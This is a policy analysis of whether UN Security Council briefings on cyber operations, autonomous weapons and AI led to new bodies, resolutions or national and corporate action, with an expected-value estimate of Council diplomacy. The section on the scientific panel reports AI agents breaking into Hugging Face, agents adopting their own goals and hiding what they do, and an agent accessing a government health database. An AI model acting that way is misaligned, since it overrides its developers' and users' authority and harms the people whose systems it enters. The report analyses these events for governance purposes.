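An inquiry might have been useful, because investigators could have examined the wreckage, the software settings and the orders given to operators. The Council has better powers for this task than the expert group in Geneva. But an inquiry would have been difficult, because the evidence of how a drone selected its target may not survive the explosion, and Turkey and the Tripoli government had little reason to cooperate.

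Under the 2026 definition, a Kargu-2 with the capability the panel described would probably count as an autonomous weapon even if an operator had flown it by hand throughout. To decide whether anyone had broken the law, investigators would still need to know how the operator used it.

### Comparison with cyber operations and AI

States agreed on the guiding principles for autonomous weapons five years after their first informal meeting on the subject, while the eleven cyber norms came eleven years after the first expert group on cyber operations began work. The cyber norms predate the Council's first meeting on cybersecurity, so Council briefings cannot explain either result.

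Since November 2016 the Council has held ten thematic meetings on cyber operations and none on autonomous weapons. In that time, states meeting outside the Council agreed on guidance for the cyber norms, a directory of contacts and a permanent forum. For autonomous weapons, they agreed on the principles, a detailed set of elements and a mandate to draft an instrument. The institutions for cyber operations are stronger, but states are closer to a possible treaty on what they may do with autonomous weapons. The Council has held seven meetings on AI since 2023, and there has been no comparable negotiation on AI and security, though the UN also took up AI later than the other two subjects.

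If Council briefings did much to speed up negotiations, one would expect a different pattern. This one suggests that negotiations on a technology can advance far without briefings, and that briefings do not guarantee faster progress. The comparison cannot rule out a modest effect, because it covers only three subjects and they differ in other ways. Autonomous weapons had an existing weapons treaty with regular Review Conferences, an organized campaign from 2013, and the support of the ICRC, any of which could matter more than ten Council meetings.

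This comparison is also imperfect. Guterres and others have argued for a treaty on autonomous weapons at Council meetings on AI, so the subject received some of the publicity that a dedicated meeting would have provided. States may also have kept it out of the Council partly because the Geneva talks were making progress. If so, the comparison would make briefings look less useful than they are.

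## The UN's new bodies and resolutions on AI

When the Security Council first met on AI, in July 2023, the UN had no forum on AI comparable to its expert groups on cyber operations and autonomous weapons. Three years later it had a scientific panel, an annual conference and a growing set of General Assembly resolutions. Secretary-General António Guterres announced the panel's forerunner, an advisory body on AI, at that first Council meeting. At first sight, this is the strongest case of a technology briefing leading to a new institution.

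### The advisory body and the July 2023 announcement

In *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, Guterres (2023) welcomed calls for a new UN entity to help govern AI. He told members that "as a first step" he was convening a high-level advisory board, which would report on the options by the end of the year. The speech does not indicate that the board had earlier origins.

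The idea dated from June 2020, when Guterres wrote in the UN's *Roadmap for Digital Cooperation* that he intended to establish an advisory body on AI, made up of governments, UN agencies, companies, universities and civil society groups. The Council had held only three of its 28 technology meetings by then, none of them on AI. The plan seems to have made little progress until after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The UN proposed the body again in a policy brief dated 25 April 2023, this time to be set up by member states.

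Guterres then decided to create it himself. "It's my intention to create a high-level advisory body," he said at a press conference on 12 June (Xinhua, *UN chief supports creation of AI watchdog body*, 2023). Fortune (2023) reported that he planned to appoint it in September. On 14 July, a month after the press conference, Britain sent him its concept note for the Council meeting (UN Security Council, *Maintenance of international peace and security*, 2023).

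The decision to create the body fails the timing test because Guterres announced it five weeks before the Council met in July. The body's launch on 26 October 2023 passes because it came after the meeting, but that doesn't show that the meeting led to it.

The text test gives no support either, because Guterres did not mention the Council at the launch, as reported in *Stressing Artificial Intelligence Could Power Extraordinary Progress for Humanity*. He linked the body's work to the Summit of the Future, a meeting of all UN members planned for September 2024, and to the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital technology that states were to negotiate for the summit.

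It is also hard to see how the Council meeting would have led to the advisory body. A Secretary-General can appoint advisers on his own authority, and there is no sign that the Council had asked him to. The meeting may have affected the schedule, if his speech there was the first time he promised a report by the end of the year. But he could just as well have chosen that deadline while planning the work, and the body delivered only preliminary recommendations by then.

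The body would almost certainly have appeared in much the same form that autumn without the meeting. Guterres had already decided to create it and planned to appoint it in September, but he launched it in late October, so the meeting did not speed it up. Announcing the plan to the Council may have made it harder for him to let it lapse again, but there is little sign that he wanted to in 2023.

### From the advisory body to the Global Digital Compact

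The UN's advisory body on AI had 39 members who served in a personal capacity, according to the IISD, a research institute that reports on UN negotiations. It published an interim report in December 2023 and its final report in September 2024. It called for a group of scientific experts on AI, modeled on the UN's climate panel, to brief governments on emerging risks and identify where more research was needed, according to The Star's *AI development cannot be left to market whim, UN experts warn* (2024).

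The draft of the Global Digital Compact already contained the same proposal, so the final report cannot have introduced it. The interim report may have helped, since Guterres had designed the advisory body to feed its recommendations into the negotiations. States adopted the Compact on 22 September 2024 as an annex to the Pact for the Future, committing to create a scientific panel and a dialogue on governing AI. The UN traces the panel to this commitment. The July 2023 Council meeting would deserve a small share of the credit for the panel if it had led to the advisory body, but the panel came out of work by the Secretary-General's office and the Assembly, without the Council's involvement.

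Guterres had also wanted a stronger body. At his June 2023 press conference, he favored an agency inspired by the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. In the Security Council, he named that agency, the International Civil Aviation Organization and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as possible models. States chose a body similar to the climate panel, which assesses research but has no enforcement powers.

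The General Assembly adopted its first resolutions devoted to AI while the same negotiations were under way. The United States led one in March 2024, on safe and trustworthy AI for sustainable development, and China led another in July, on helping developing countries build the skills and infrastructure to use AI. The Assembly adopted both without a vote. They came eight and twelve months after the Security Council's first meeting on AI, but they dealt with development, which was not the subject of that meeting. The two countries could agree to each other's texts partly because neither covered military uses of AI.

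### How the panel and the Dialogue work

States negotiated the details for another eleven months and settled them on 26 August 2025 in resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). This resolution also passed without a vote, according to the Assembly's official record.

| | Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | Global Dialogue on AI Governance |
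|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | 40 experts in a personal capacity, for three years; at most two of the same nationality or affiliation | Governments, companies, researchers, civil society |
| Task | Assess existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts | Discuss cooperation and share lessons |
| Frequency | One report a year, plus short briefs as needed | Up to two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York |
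| Result | Findings that do not prescribe policy | A summary by the two co-chairs |
| Audience | The Dialogue, and the Assembly up to twice a year | Governments, and the review of the Compact |
| Limits | Civilian AI only | Civilian AI only |

The panel has no power to inspect a company or demand access to a model. UN News (2026) calls its role "scientific rather than regulatory." The AI panel's members decide what goes into their reports, whereas governments approve the summaries of the climate panel's reports line by line. This allows the AI panel to work quickly and write bluntly, but governments can more easily ignore findings they have not approved.

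Neither body is permanent, unlike the Global Mechanism on cyberspace. The Assembly may reconsider both when it reviews the Compact in the session that begins in September 2027, possibly well before the first members' terms end.

The exclusion of military AI matters most for the Council, and it became stricter during the negotiations. In a second revised draft, published in June (UN, 2025), "non-military domain" described only the commitments in the Compact. The third draft, dated 24 June (UN, 2025), applied the limit to the resolution itself. The fourth, issued on 17 July (UN, 2025), also applied it to the activities of the panel and the Dialogue, and the Assembly kept that wording. Under the third draft, the panel might have argued that it could choose to study military AI later, but the final text leaves little room for that.

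The distinction between civilian and military AI will be hard to maintain, because an army can use the same model as a bank. But applying it strictly would keep the panel from examining AI targeting, autonomous weapons and nuclear command, which are some of the uses of AI closest to the Council's mandate.

The resolution never mentions the Council. The Dialogue formally launched on 25 September 2025, according to the IISD, in the middle of the Council's first open debate on AI. The overlap was a coincidence, as the Assembly had already decided in August to launch the Dialogue that week, when many leaders are in New York anyway.

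The first serious dispute was over the panel's membership. Desmarais (2026) reported in *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* that the Assembly appointed the 40 members in February 2026 despite strong opposition from the United States. The vote was 117 to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States. Less than six months earlier, the United States had let the resolution creating the panel pass without a vote.

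### The panel's reports and the first Dialogue

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published a preliminary report on 1 July, less than five months after the Assembly appointed its members. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, of Canada, and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. The panel has two American and two Chinese members, the maximum for one nationality, and one member each from Russia, France and Britain.

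Much of the report is about health, education, jobs and the gap between rich and poor countries. On security, the panel found that reliable ways to keep control of highly autonomous systems are lacking, and that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions. It cited one study in which the length of software tasks that leading systems could complete doubled every four to seven months. It also described an "evidence dilemma" in which governments need evidence before they act but may get it too late.

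According to estimates in the report, the United States has 75% of the computing power of the world's top 500 AI supercomputers, and China has 15%. Most other countries lack the expertise even to assess the most capable models. A binding Council rule on frontier AI would therefore mainly affect two states that can each veto it.

The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The panel's findings were on the program, and its first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026). The strongest outcome the resolution provides for a Dialogue is a summary by the co-chairs, which governments do not negotiate and need not follow. The meeting may have been most useful for giving the panel a deadline. The Council's October 2024 meeting also gave Switzerland a deadline for its statement, but the Assembly set the date for the Dialogue.

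The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first short brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, on 21 September 2026, two days before France's briefing at the Council. It examined the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. According to the brief, loss of control requires a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it, and all three were present that summer. The immediate lesson was that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked, but the more serious one was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and hide what they are doing.

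The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not find the uncertainty reassuring. It suggested that AI safety may no longer concern only the companies that build AI, and may now affect collective security. Collective security is the Council's responsibility, so the panel had raised a Council matter within its first year, even though it was confined to civilian AI. The panel also warned that a local failure could cross national borders. According to the Center on International Cooperation, Australia's prime minister disclosed on the day of the Council meeting that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics.

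Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the panel treated the incident primarily as a failure of the model's alignment and neglected corporate oversight and liability. They also object to the panel's choice of case and its lack of openness about how it works. Virginia Dignum had been a member of the earlier advisory body, so the criticism does not come from opponents of UN work on AI.

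The criticism is partly fair. The panel recognized the security lapses and cited incident reporting and independent scrutiny in aviation and medicine as practices to build on, but it emphasized what the agents did. The difference matters to governments deciding how to respond, because they can hold a company liable under existing law without waiting for researchers to explain why a model misbehaved. A company that runs poorly understood agents behind weak safeguards has failed in two ways, so both accounts can be true of the same incident.

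### Resolutions on military AI and nuclear command

States discuss military AI separately, in the Assembly's First Committee. The Netherlands and South Korea sponsored the first resolution on it, 79/239, which passed in December 2024 by 159 votes to 2 (Russia and North Korea), with 5 abstentions. The Assembly affirmed that international law applies to military AI at every stage of a system's life and asked the Secretary-General to collect views and report on what the technology means for peace and security.

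The Netherlands and South Korea were already running the campaign that produced the resolution when the Council met in July 2023. The Netherlands had hosted an international summit on responsible military AI that February, with South Korea as co-host. At the Council meeting, Guterres said he would recommend a multilateral process to develop norms for military uses of AI. The resolution is close to that recommendation and came 17 months later, so the timing is consistent with his speech having influenced it. South Korea sat on the Council in 2024 and 2025 and convened technology meetings there, which suggests that one government's interest drove the work both on the resolution and in the Council.

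In December 2025 the Assembly adopted resolution 80/58, which provided for three days of informal exchanges on military AI in Geneva in 2026. Governments can compare positions there but have no mandate to negotiate. Military AI still has no scientific panel, so states have less shared evidence for discussing targeting and decision support than for discussing chatbots or AI's effect on jobs.

The Assembly was more divided over the risks of integrating AI into nuclear command and control systems. In the same month, it adopted a resolution on these risks by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The resolution mainly concerns keeping humans in control of these systems. Nuclear-armed states were among the opponents, which limits its effect because only they can carry it out.

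Those states do not necessarily want machines to make launch decisions. The United States, Britain and France had committed themselves to human control of these decisions in 2022, and Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the principle at a bilateral meeting in November 2024. They probably objected less to the principle than to having the Assembly supervise nuclear command. Guterres had asked for agreement on the same principle at the Council in July 2023, but no Council text is known to contain it.

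### The call for safeguards within a year

In November 2026 Guterres gave governments another deadline. Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reports that he asked countries to develop, within a year, a globally inclusive framework for managing AI risks, with international oversight to keep humans in control. The article appeared before dawn in New York on 24 November, so the call was already public when the Council opened its debate on technology that day.

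In the debate, Guterres asked for much the same framework and told members to use the panel and the Dialogue to build it. Xinhua's account of the speech does not include the one-year deadline. He had already made the proposal elsewhere before bringing it to the Council, as in July 2023.

The deadline will be difficult to meet. Guterres leaves office on 31 December 2026, so a successor who did not choose the date will have to finish the work. The next Dialogue, in New York in 2027, takes place before the deadline, and its co-chairs have to consult governments on common priorities for governing AI. But those consultations are meant to inform the Compact's review, which is due in the Assembly session that starts in September 2027. Even without delays, governments will have only about two months of that session before the deadline.

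AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in the Assembly's general debate in September 2026, up from five speeches four years earlier, so lack of interest is not the main obstacle. The harder problem is that Guterres wants independent international oversight, but the United States had told the Council two months before that dialogue on AI must not drift towards global governance. The United States and China have shown no sign of accepting his deadline. His earlier deadline, for a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026, is about to pass, and states have not yet agreed even to negotiate one.

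### The Council's missing link to the new bodies

The NYU Center on International Cooperation describes a growing divide between the Council and the rest of the UN. It argues that member states have built scientific panels and regular processes on AI elsewhere, but that the Council has created "no systematic way" to draw on them.

The panel's co-chairs update the General Assembly up to twice a year and present their report at the Dialogue. No rule requires them to send the report to the Security Council or the Council to discuss it. The Council hears from the panel only if a member, usually the one holding the presidency, invites someone from it.

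France had Bengio brief the Council in September 2026, two days after the General Assembly's AI panel, which he co-chairs, published its findings on Hugging Face. This was as close as the Council has come to using the panel's work, and the panel influenced the Council rather than the reverse. But the briefing is weak evidence of a lasting connection, because Bengio was already expected to speak at the Council's AI debate in September 2025, five months before the panel had any members. France may have chosen him as much for his fame as a computer scientist as for his role on the panel.

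The Center also points out that the Council has done little to work out when an AI-related danger would count as a threat to the peace under Article 39 of the Charter. The Council also has few ways to establish who is responsible when a private company's system causes harm across borders. The panel could help with the technical side of both questions, for example by explaining whether an agent acted on instructions, but not if the system belonged to an army.

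This separation does limited harm, because all 15 Council members also sit in the Assembly and their diplomats can read the panel's reports on the day they appear. But the Council has no fixed occasion on which it must consider them. The reports of the experts on North Korea provided such an occasion for years, yet China and Russia still vetoed the 2022 draft resolution that drew on them. Regular reports from the AI panel might likewise lead to better-informed proposals, but they would not make the permanent members more willing to accept those proposals.

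## What governments and companies did after the briefings

A government can act on a Council briefing even if the Council adopts nothing. A law, budget, institution, public pledge or change in military practice counts here as an effect of a briefing only if the government or an official document links it to that briefing.

By that standard, the one modest case is India's support for Unite Aware, the mapping platform for UN missions, which India announced around its August 2021 debate. No government appears to have credited any national action to a Council meeting on cyber operations or AI. This is moderate evidence that these meetings prompted none, because states like to advertise their presidencies and a diplomat would have good reason to mention a new law that came out of one. But a minister presenting the same law to voters might well leave the UN out.

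### The convening states

Britain, South Korea and the United States each took a major step in AI policy within a few months of convening a formal Council meeting on technology. France is not known to have taken such a step since its September 2026 briefing.

| State | Council meeting | Related national action | Earlier origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | AI, July 2023 | AI Safety Summit and AI Safety Institute, November 2023 | Summit announced in June 2023; taskforce behind the institute announced in April 2023 |
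| South Korea | Cyber threats, June 2024 | AI Safety Institute, November 2024 | Promised at the Seoul AI summit, May 2024 |
| South Korea | AI, September 2025 | AI Basic Act, in force January 2026 | Passed in December 2024 |
| United States | AI, December 2024 | Export limits on AI chips, January 2025 | Under discussion by October 2024 |
| France | AI, September 2026 | None known by early December 2026 | National institute for evaluating AI created in January 2025 |

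Britain used its briefing to publicize a policy it already had. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had announced the AI Safety Summit almost six weeks before the Council met, and James Cleverly, who chaired the meeting, told members about it in his speech. The AI Safety Institute grew out of a taskforce that already had £100 million. At most, the briefing may have helped Britain recruit guests for the summit, above all China, whose attendance was controversial in London. But Cleverly had a much better opportunity to discuss China's attendance when he visited Beijing that August.

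South Korea's National Assembly passed its AI law nine months before the country's open debate on AI, so the debate could not have prompted the law's passage, even though the law took effect four months after it. Seoul hosted a military AI summit in September 2024, less than three months after South Korea's Council debate on cyber threats, but the summit was the second in a series that had begun in The Hague in 2023.

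The summits also produced less than their publicity suggested. Newsday noted in September 2025 that those organized by Britain, South Korea and France had led only to non-binding pledges. The safety institutes are more substantial because they have staff and budgets, but both governments had committed to this work before they chaired a Council meeting on technology.

In the United States, the election affected AI policy far more than the briefing did. The Biden administration published its chip rules 25 days after Antony Blinken chaired the Council, and it left office a month after the briefing. President Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day in office, and his administration dropped the chip rules that May.

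The Trump administration has since acted on frontier AI for its own reasons. By July 2026 it was discussing voluntary safety standards for new models with American companies, according to Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). It had also pressed Anthropic to disable two models worldwide after a hacking incident linked to China. Both steps came at least two months before the September Council meeting, so they are an obvious alternative explanation for any American safety standards that appear now.

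France may not have wanted national action from the September meeting. The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Hugging Face execs to brief UNSC on AI dangers, capabilities* reports that a European diplomat told Reuters the main objective was to draw attention to the practical risks of AI escaping control. The day before the meeting, President Macron had told the General Assembly that "we must build the capacity to audit these models" (Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026)). If France now spends more on auditing, the Council meeting will have been part of that policy and probably not its cause. Ten weeks is in any case too short a time to expect a new law or budget.

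### The US-China incident channel

On 23 September 2026, Bengio and Altman asked the Council for a system for reporting AI incidents. Two days later, the White House announced that the United States and China would set up a communication channel for AI incidents. Events before the meeting largely rule out the briefing as the cause, although the announcement looks more like a quick success than any other national action that followed a technology briefing.

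| Date in 2026 | Event | Distance from the Council meeting |
|---|---|---|
| 14 May | Trump and Xi meet in Beijing, with AI guardrails under discussion | 19 weeks before |
| 21 July | Press reports of AI talks planned for September | 9 weeks before |
| 20 September | The United States says it has proposed an incident notification system | 3 days before |
| 23 September | Xi's visit to the United States begins | Same day |
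| 25 September | The White House announces the dialogue and the channel | 2 days after |
| 19 November | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen | 8 weeks after |

In Beijing, the two delegations discussed a protocol to keep non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models, according to *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026). CISS, a Tsinghua University institute, writes that the presidents also agreed there to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI (*Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*). The more specific idea of incident warnings was public by 20 September, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it to reporters after talks with Vice Premier He Lifeng (ABC News, *Bessent*, 2026). Only the final agreement, not the proposal, therefore passes the timing test.

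The two events fell in the same week because of the UN calendar. Trump invited Xi for 24 September at the May state dinner, and CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026) notes that the date coincided with the General Assembly. France scheduled its Council meeting for that week, when foreign ministers were already in New York.

The text of the US-China agreement doesn't link it to the Council either. The list in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) covers AI, tariffs, Iran and two pandas, but not the Council. Bessent said in November that Trump had directed the dialogue, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). The Center on International Cooperation treats the agreement as a narrow deal separate from UN processes, "where these efforts might eventually meet."

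Trump and Xi chose the bilateral route in May, before France held the Council presidency and before the July break-in at Hugging Face. This timing weakens the argument that the Council mattered indirectly, by making a bilateral deal look attractive to governments that disliked the alternative. The argument has some support, since Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September that he rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI, and a channel with one other government avoids such a scheme.

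What governments do could still influence the Council. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told the Associated Press that a notification mechanism "sets a precedent that other countries may follow." The Council would find it easier to discuss incident reporting if the United States and China, the permanent members with the most advanced AI companies, were already doing it.

The United States and China have pledged to create a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents, but they have not yet built it. When the agreement came out, it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Nearly eight weeks later, public statements still did not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S.-China AI Talks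 Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*).

The November understanding on military AI is vaguer. Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, but he also said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The first wording would cover a drone choosing a single target, but the second might not. Voice of America (2026) reported that no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement. According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither side has explained how the agreement would work in practice.

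Five days after the Shenzhen meeting, Guterres told the Council that humans "must always retain control over life-and-death decisions," Xinhua reported. He had told the Council much the same about nuclear weapons in July 2023, and Biden and Xi accepted that narrower principle in 2024. Governments have repeated the idea in so many places that only a statement from someone at the Shenzhen meeting could show that its version came from the Council.

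### What the companies did

Altman and Amodei asked for common standards and state verification, which need governments. The companies can report incidents and give outside testers access without governments, so their conduct since September is a fair test of whether the meeting changed anything for them.

Companies have moved furthest on outside testing. Three weeks after the Council met, Anthropic gave six staff members from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. In mid-November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with METR and three other assessors. All four publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

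These arrangements provide scrutiny but no shared standard, since each company set its own terms. METR's presence at both companies may eventually make their results easier to compare. The Council probably did not prompt these arrangements, because METR had already published an investigation of the Hugging Face break-in in August. *AISN #82* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) also reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had come close to agreeing to stress-test each other's public models earlier in 2026.

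Companies have made less visible progress on incident reporting. None of the three is known to have set up the fast, common system that Altman described. The closest step was a disclosure of vulnerabilities, which he wanted governments and technical experts to share through secure channels. On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in widely used cryptography. They told the US government first and are withholding the methods, according to their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency heard about the discovery from the Americans. Disclosure of this kind goes through one government and its allies, whereas Altman had asked the Council for international cooperation.

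Requests for stronger rules also predate the meeting. In September 2025, senior employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined a public call for a binding international agreement on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026, Newsday reported. Amodei's proposed ban on AI-assisted biological weapons would fit as one of these red lines. Governments have not agreed on any so far, and the deadline is less than four weeks away.

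Amodei's announcement of 30 November is a harder case. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he wrote that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Anthropic was one of the companies Bengio was addressing when he told the Council, less than ten weeks earlier, that they were able to slow down.

The delay clearly passes only the timing test. Amodei gave security and alignment as the reasons and said no incident had prompted the decision. There is no known mechanism, since the Council requested nothing from Anthropic and has no means of following up. There is also reason to think the delay would have happened without the Council. According to the Center on International Cooperation, calls to slow frontier development were already growing before the meeting, some from within the industry. Customers,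 employees, regulators and the company's own test results could all influence a training schedule more directly than the Council could.

The briefings may still have contributed a little to the delay. An executive who has warned 15 governments about losing control of AI may find it more awkward to proceed at full speed, and Bengio's challenge was public. But even if the briefings caused the whole delay, their effect would be small, because forecasters at the AI Futures Project (2026) estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

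### Effects that leave no public trace

Some effects of a briefing would not appear in any law or announcement, and the people involved would have no reason to mention the Council in public. After hearing about ransomware, a diplomat might send a cable home that leads the health ministry to test its hospitals' backups. A government might call off a cyber operation because it expects to be accused at the UN. A company preparing its chief executive's speech to the Council might discover that its teams define an "incident" differently, and agree on one definition.

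Such effects are probably easier to find in governments that came to the meeting with few policies or experts than in the convening states, which already had both. Algeria's foreign minister told the September 2025 debate that only 10 of the African Union's 55 members had adopted the regulations that AI requires, according to Newsday. A researcher could ask African states that have since written such rules where the first draft came from. Advice from the African Union, foreign donors or companies would be the main rival explanations.

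Cables and voting instructions could show whether a foreign ministry changed its position after a meeting, and budget requests could show whether officials used the briefing to justify spending. For companies, dated internal memos would be most useful, especially any from before 23 September that discuss a training delay or a reporting policy. An August memo proposing Anthropic's delay would almost rule out the Council as the origin of the idea, while an early October memo citing Bengio's speech would be strong evidence that the idea came from the Council.

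Interviews are quicker to arrange. The best people to interview are those who drafted a policy, not those who organized the briefing. The interviewer should ask what prompted the policy before mentioning the Council. If several drafters named the same briefing unprompted, that would be stronger evidence of its influence than the convening state's own assessment.

Britain normally opens government records after 20 years, so its papers on the July 2023 briefing are due around 2043, though officials can withhold those that would harm foreign relations. Freedom-of-information requests could produce some material sooner, probably with the diplomatic passages removed. Companies have no equivalent duty to open their archives, but lawsuits sometimes make their internal emails public.

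## The expected value of AI risk diplomacy at the Council

Britain's records on the July 2023 briefing may not open until around 2043, but governments and advocacy groups have to decide now how much effort to spend on AI at the Council. One way is to estimate the effort's expected value, which is the chance that it brings about an outcome multiplied by the value of that outcome, minus the cost. They should then compare the result with the best other use of the same people and money, because an effort can be worth more than it costs and still be worth less than an alternative.

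### The chance of a Council text on AI

The Council has held seven thematic meetings solely on AI, or eight counting Latvia's November 2026 debate, which had a broader title but where Guterres spoke largely about AI. None led to a product on AI. This doesn't mean the chance is zero, because if each meeting had a 5% chance of leading to one, eight in a row would still produce none about two-thirds of the time.

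Laplace's rule turns a record of successes and failures into an estimate of the chance that the next attempt will succeed. It starts by treating every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, then gives more weight to the rates that fit the record. After s successes in n attempts, the estimate is (s + 1) / (n + 2), which is the success rate after adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. For AI, with no successes in eight attempts, this is (0 + 1) / (8 + 2), or 1 in 10.

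The 95% upper bound is the highest chance that is still plausible given the record. If each meeting has a chance p of producing text, the probability that all eight produce none is (1 − p)^8, which falls to 5% when p is about 31%. The record is therefore fairly good evidence against a chance above 31%, but weak evidence against a chance of 20%, at which eight meetings would produce no text about one time in six.

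Both calculations assume that the meetings are independent attempts with the same chance of success. But the same five permanent members attend all of them and often repeat the same objections, so we learn much less from the eighth failure than from the first. If the eight meetings provide as much information as three independent ones, Laplace's rule gives 1 in 5 and the upper bound rises to 63%.

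It is also doubtful whether the meetings were attempts. Only five of the eight were formal, and there is no sign that any member circulated a draft on AI. Two of the three known drafts on technology as a theme succeeded. The 10% figure therefore combines the chance that someone will try with the chance that the attempt will work.

Politics also affects the chance of a presidential statement. The Biden administration, in office for the first two formal AI meetings, had led an Assembly resolution on AI. President Trump wants to leave AI "exactly where it is." *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts his position even with Xi Jinping's. China does not oppose international oversight within the UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). But American isolation does not make a statement much more likely, because one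 objection can block it. A serious accident could raise the chance within weeks. I would start from 10% and treat anything from 5% to 30% as defensible.

### A worked example

Suppose an advocacy group spends $500,000 campaigning for a Council text on AI, which might pay for a small team in New York for a year. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance that the Council adopts a text, a 5% chance that it would not have adopted that text without the group, and a 5% chance that the text then changes what governments or companies do. Apart from the 10%, these figures are only illustrative.

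Multiplying the three probabilities gives 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.00025, or 1 in 4,000. The group would have to run 4,000 such campaigns, at a total cost of $2 billion, to expect one success. A single campaign therefore breaks even only if the change in conduct is worth $2 billion.

That is a lot of money, but a change in conduct would be worth $2 billion if it reduced the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by 1 in 5,000. A rule that made developers stop their models from helping people build biological weapons might do that. A statement like the one on science in 2024, which contained no requests, is very unlikely to reduce the risk that much.

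A campaign that breaks even is still the wrong choice if there is a better use for the money. Suppose the group could instead spend the $500,000 campaigning for a national law, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of an equally valuable change. If each change is worth $10 billion, the expected benefit is $2.5 million for the Council campaign and $10 million for the national one. Both are worth more than they cost, but the group should choose the national campaign.

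### Which input decides the answer

Because we multiply the inputs, doubling any of the three probabilities halves the break-even value. The input we know least about is therefore the most important. The table changes one input at a time.

| Input | Starting value | Lower value and break-even | Higher value and break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a text | 10% | 5%: $4 billion | 31%: $650 million |
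| Chance that the effort made the difference | 5% | 0.5%: $20 billion | 50%: $200 million |
| Chance that the text changes conduct | 5% | 0.1%: $100 billion | 20%: $500 million |
| Cost | $500,000 | $100,000: $400 million | $2 million: $8 billion |

The expected value depends mainly on what a text would do and much less on whether the Council adopts one. The chance of adoption is the only input for which the Council's record provides much evidence, but it matters least. Varying it across its plausible range changes the break-even value by a factor of about six, compared with 200 for the chance that a text changes conduct. The value of that change in conduct is even harder to estimate.

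The chance that the effort made the difference depends mostly on who makes it. An outside group is usually one of many voices, but a Council member that writes the draft and chairs the meeting, as Switzerland did in 2024, may well be indispensable. If such a member has a 50% chance of making the difference and spends an extra $50,000, the break-even value falls from $2 billion to $20 million. The case is therefore much stronger for a government that already holds a seat than for an advocacy group starting from nothing.

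The inputs also affect each other. Members can agree more easily on a text that requires nothing, but such a text is less likely to change anyone's conduct. A campaign that weakens its draft to improve the chance of adoption may lower its expected value.

The model also leaves out the possibility that the effort does harm. A public veto could harden positions, and later negotiators could treat a weak text as the most that states will accept. If the effort had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing harm as large as the hoped-for benefit, the break-even value would rise from $2 billion to about $3.3 billion.

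### The case for working at the Council

The Council's power to bind every UN member matters most when one country's weak laws could endanger the rest, for example by letting a terrorist group develop a pathogen. Because the United States and China have vetoes, the Council can use that power more easily against terrorists and criminals than against the leading AI developers or their governments.

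A Council meeting also brings together all five permanent members. Altman told the September 2026 briefing that competing countries have sometimes come together "in the face of a powerful new technology," Reuters reported. The history of nuclear weapons supports his claim, but not the case for starting at the Council. The United States and the Soviet Union worked out most of the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons as co-chairs of a disarmament committee in Geneva, and the Council adopted a supporting resolution once the treaty was ready. Washington and Beijing now have their own dialogue on AI, so the Council mainly adds the other 13 members.

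A better argument for this diplomacy is that it could prepare the Council for a crisis. Security Council Report argues that the risks of new technologies may become fully visible only after the technologies are widely used, when the risks are harder to contain. A Council that already knew the terms, the experts and the legal options could respond faster. The Council's 2000 debate on HIV/AIDS may have helped members in this way when they took up Ebola in 2014.

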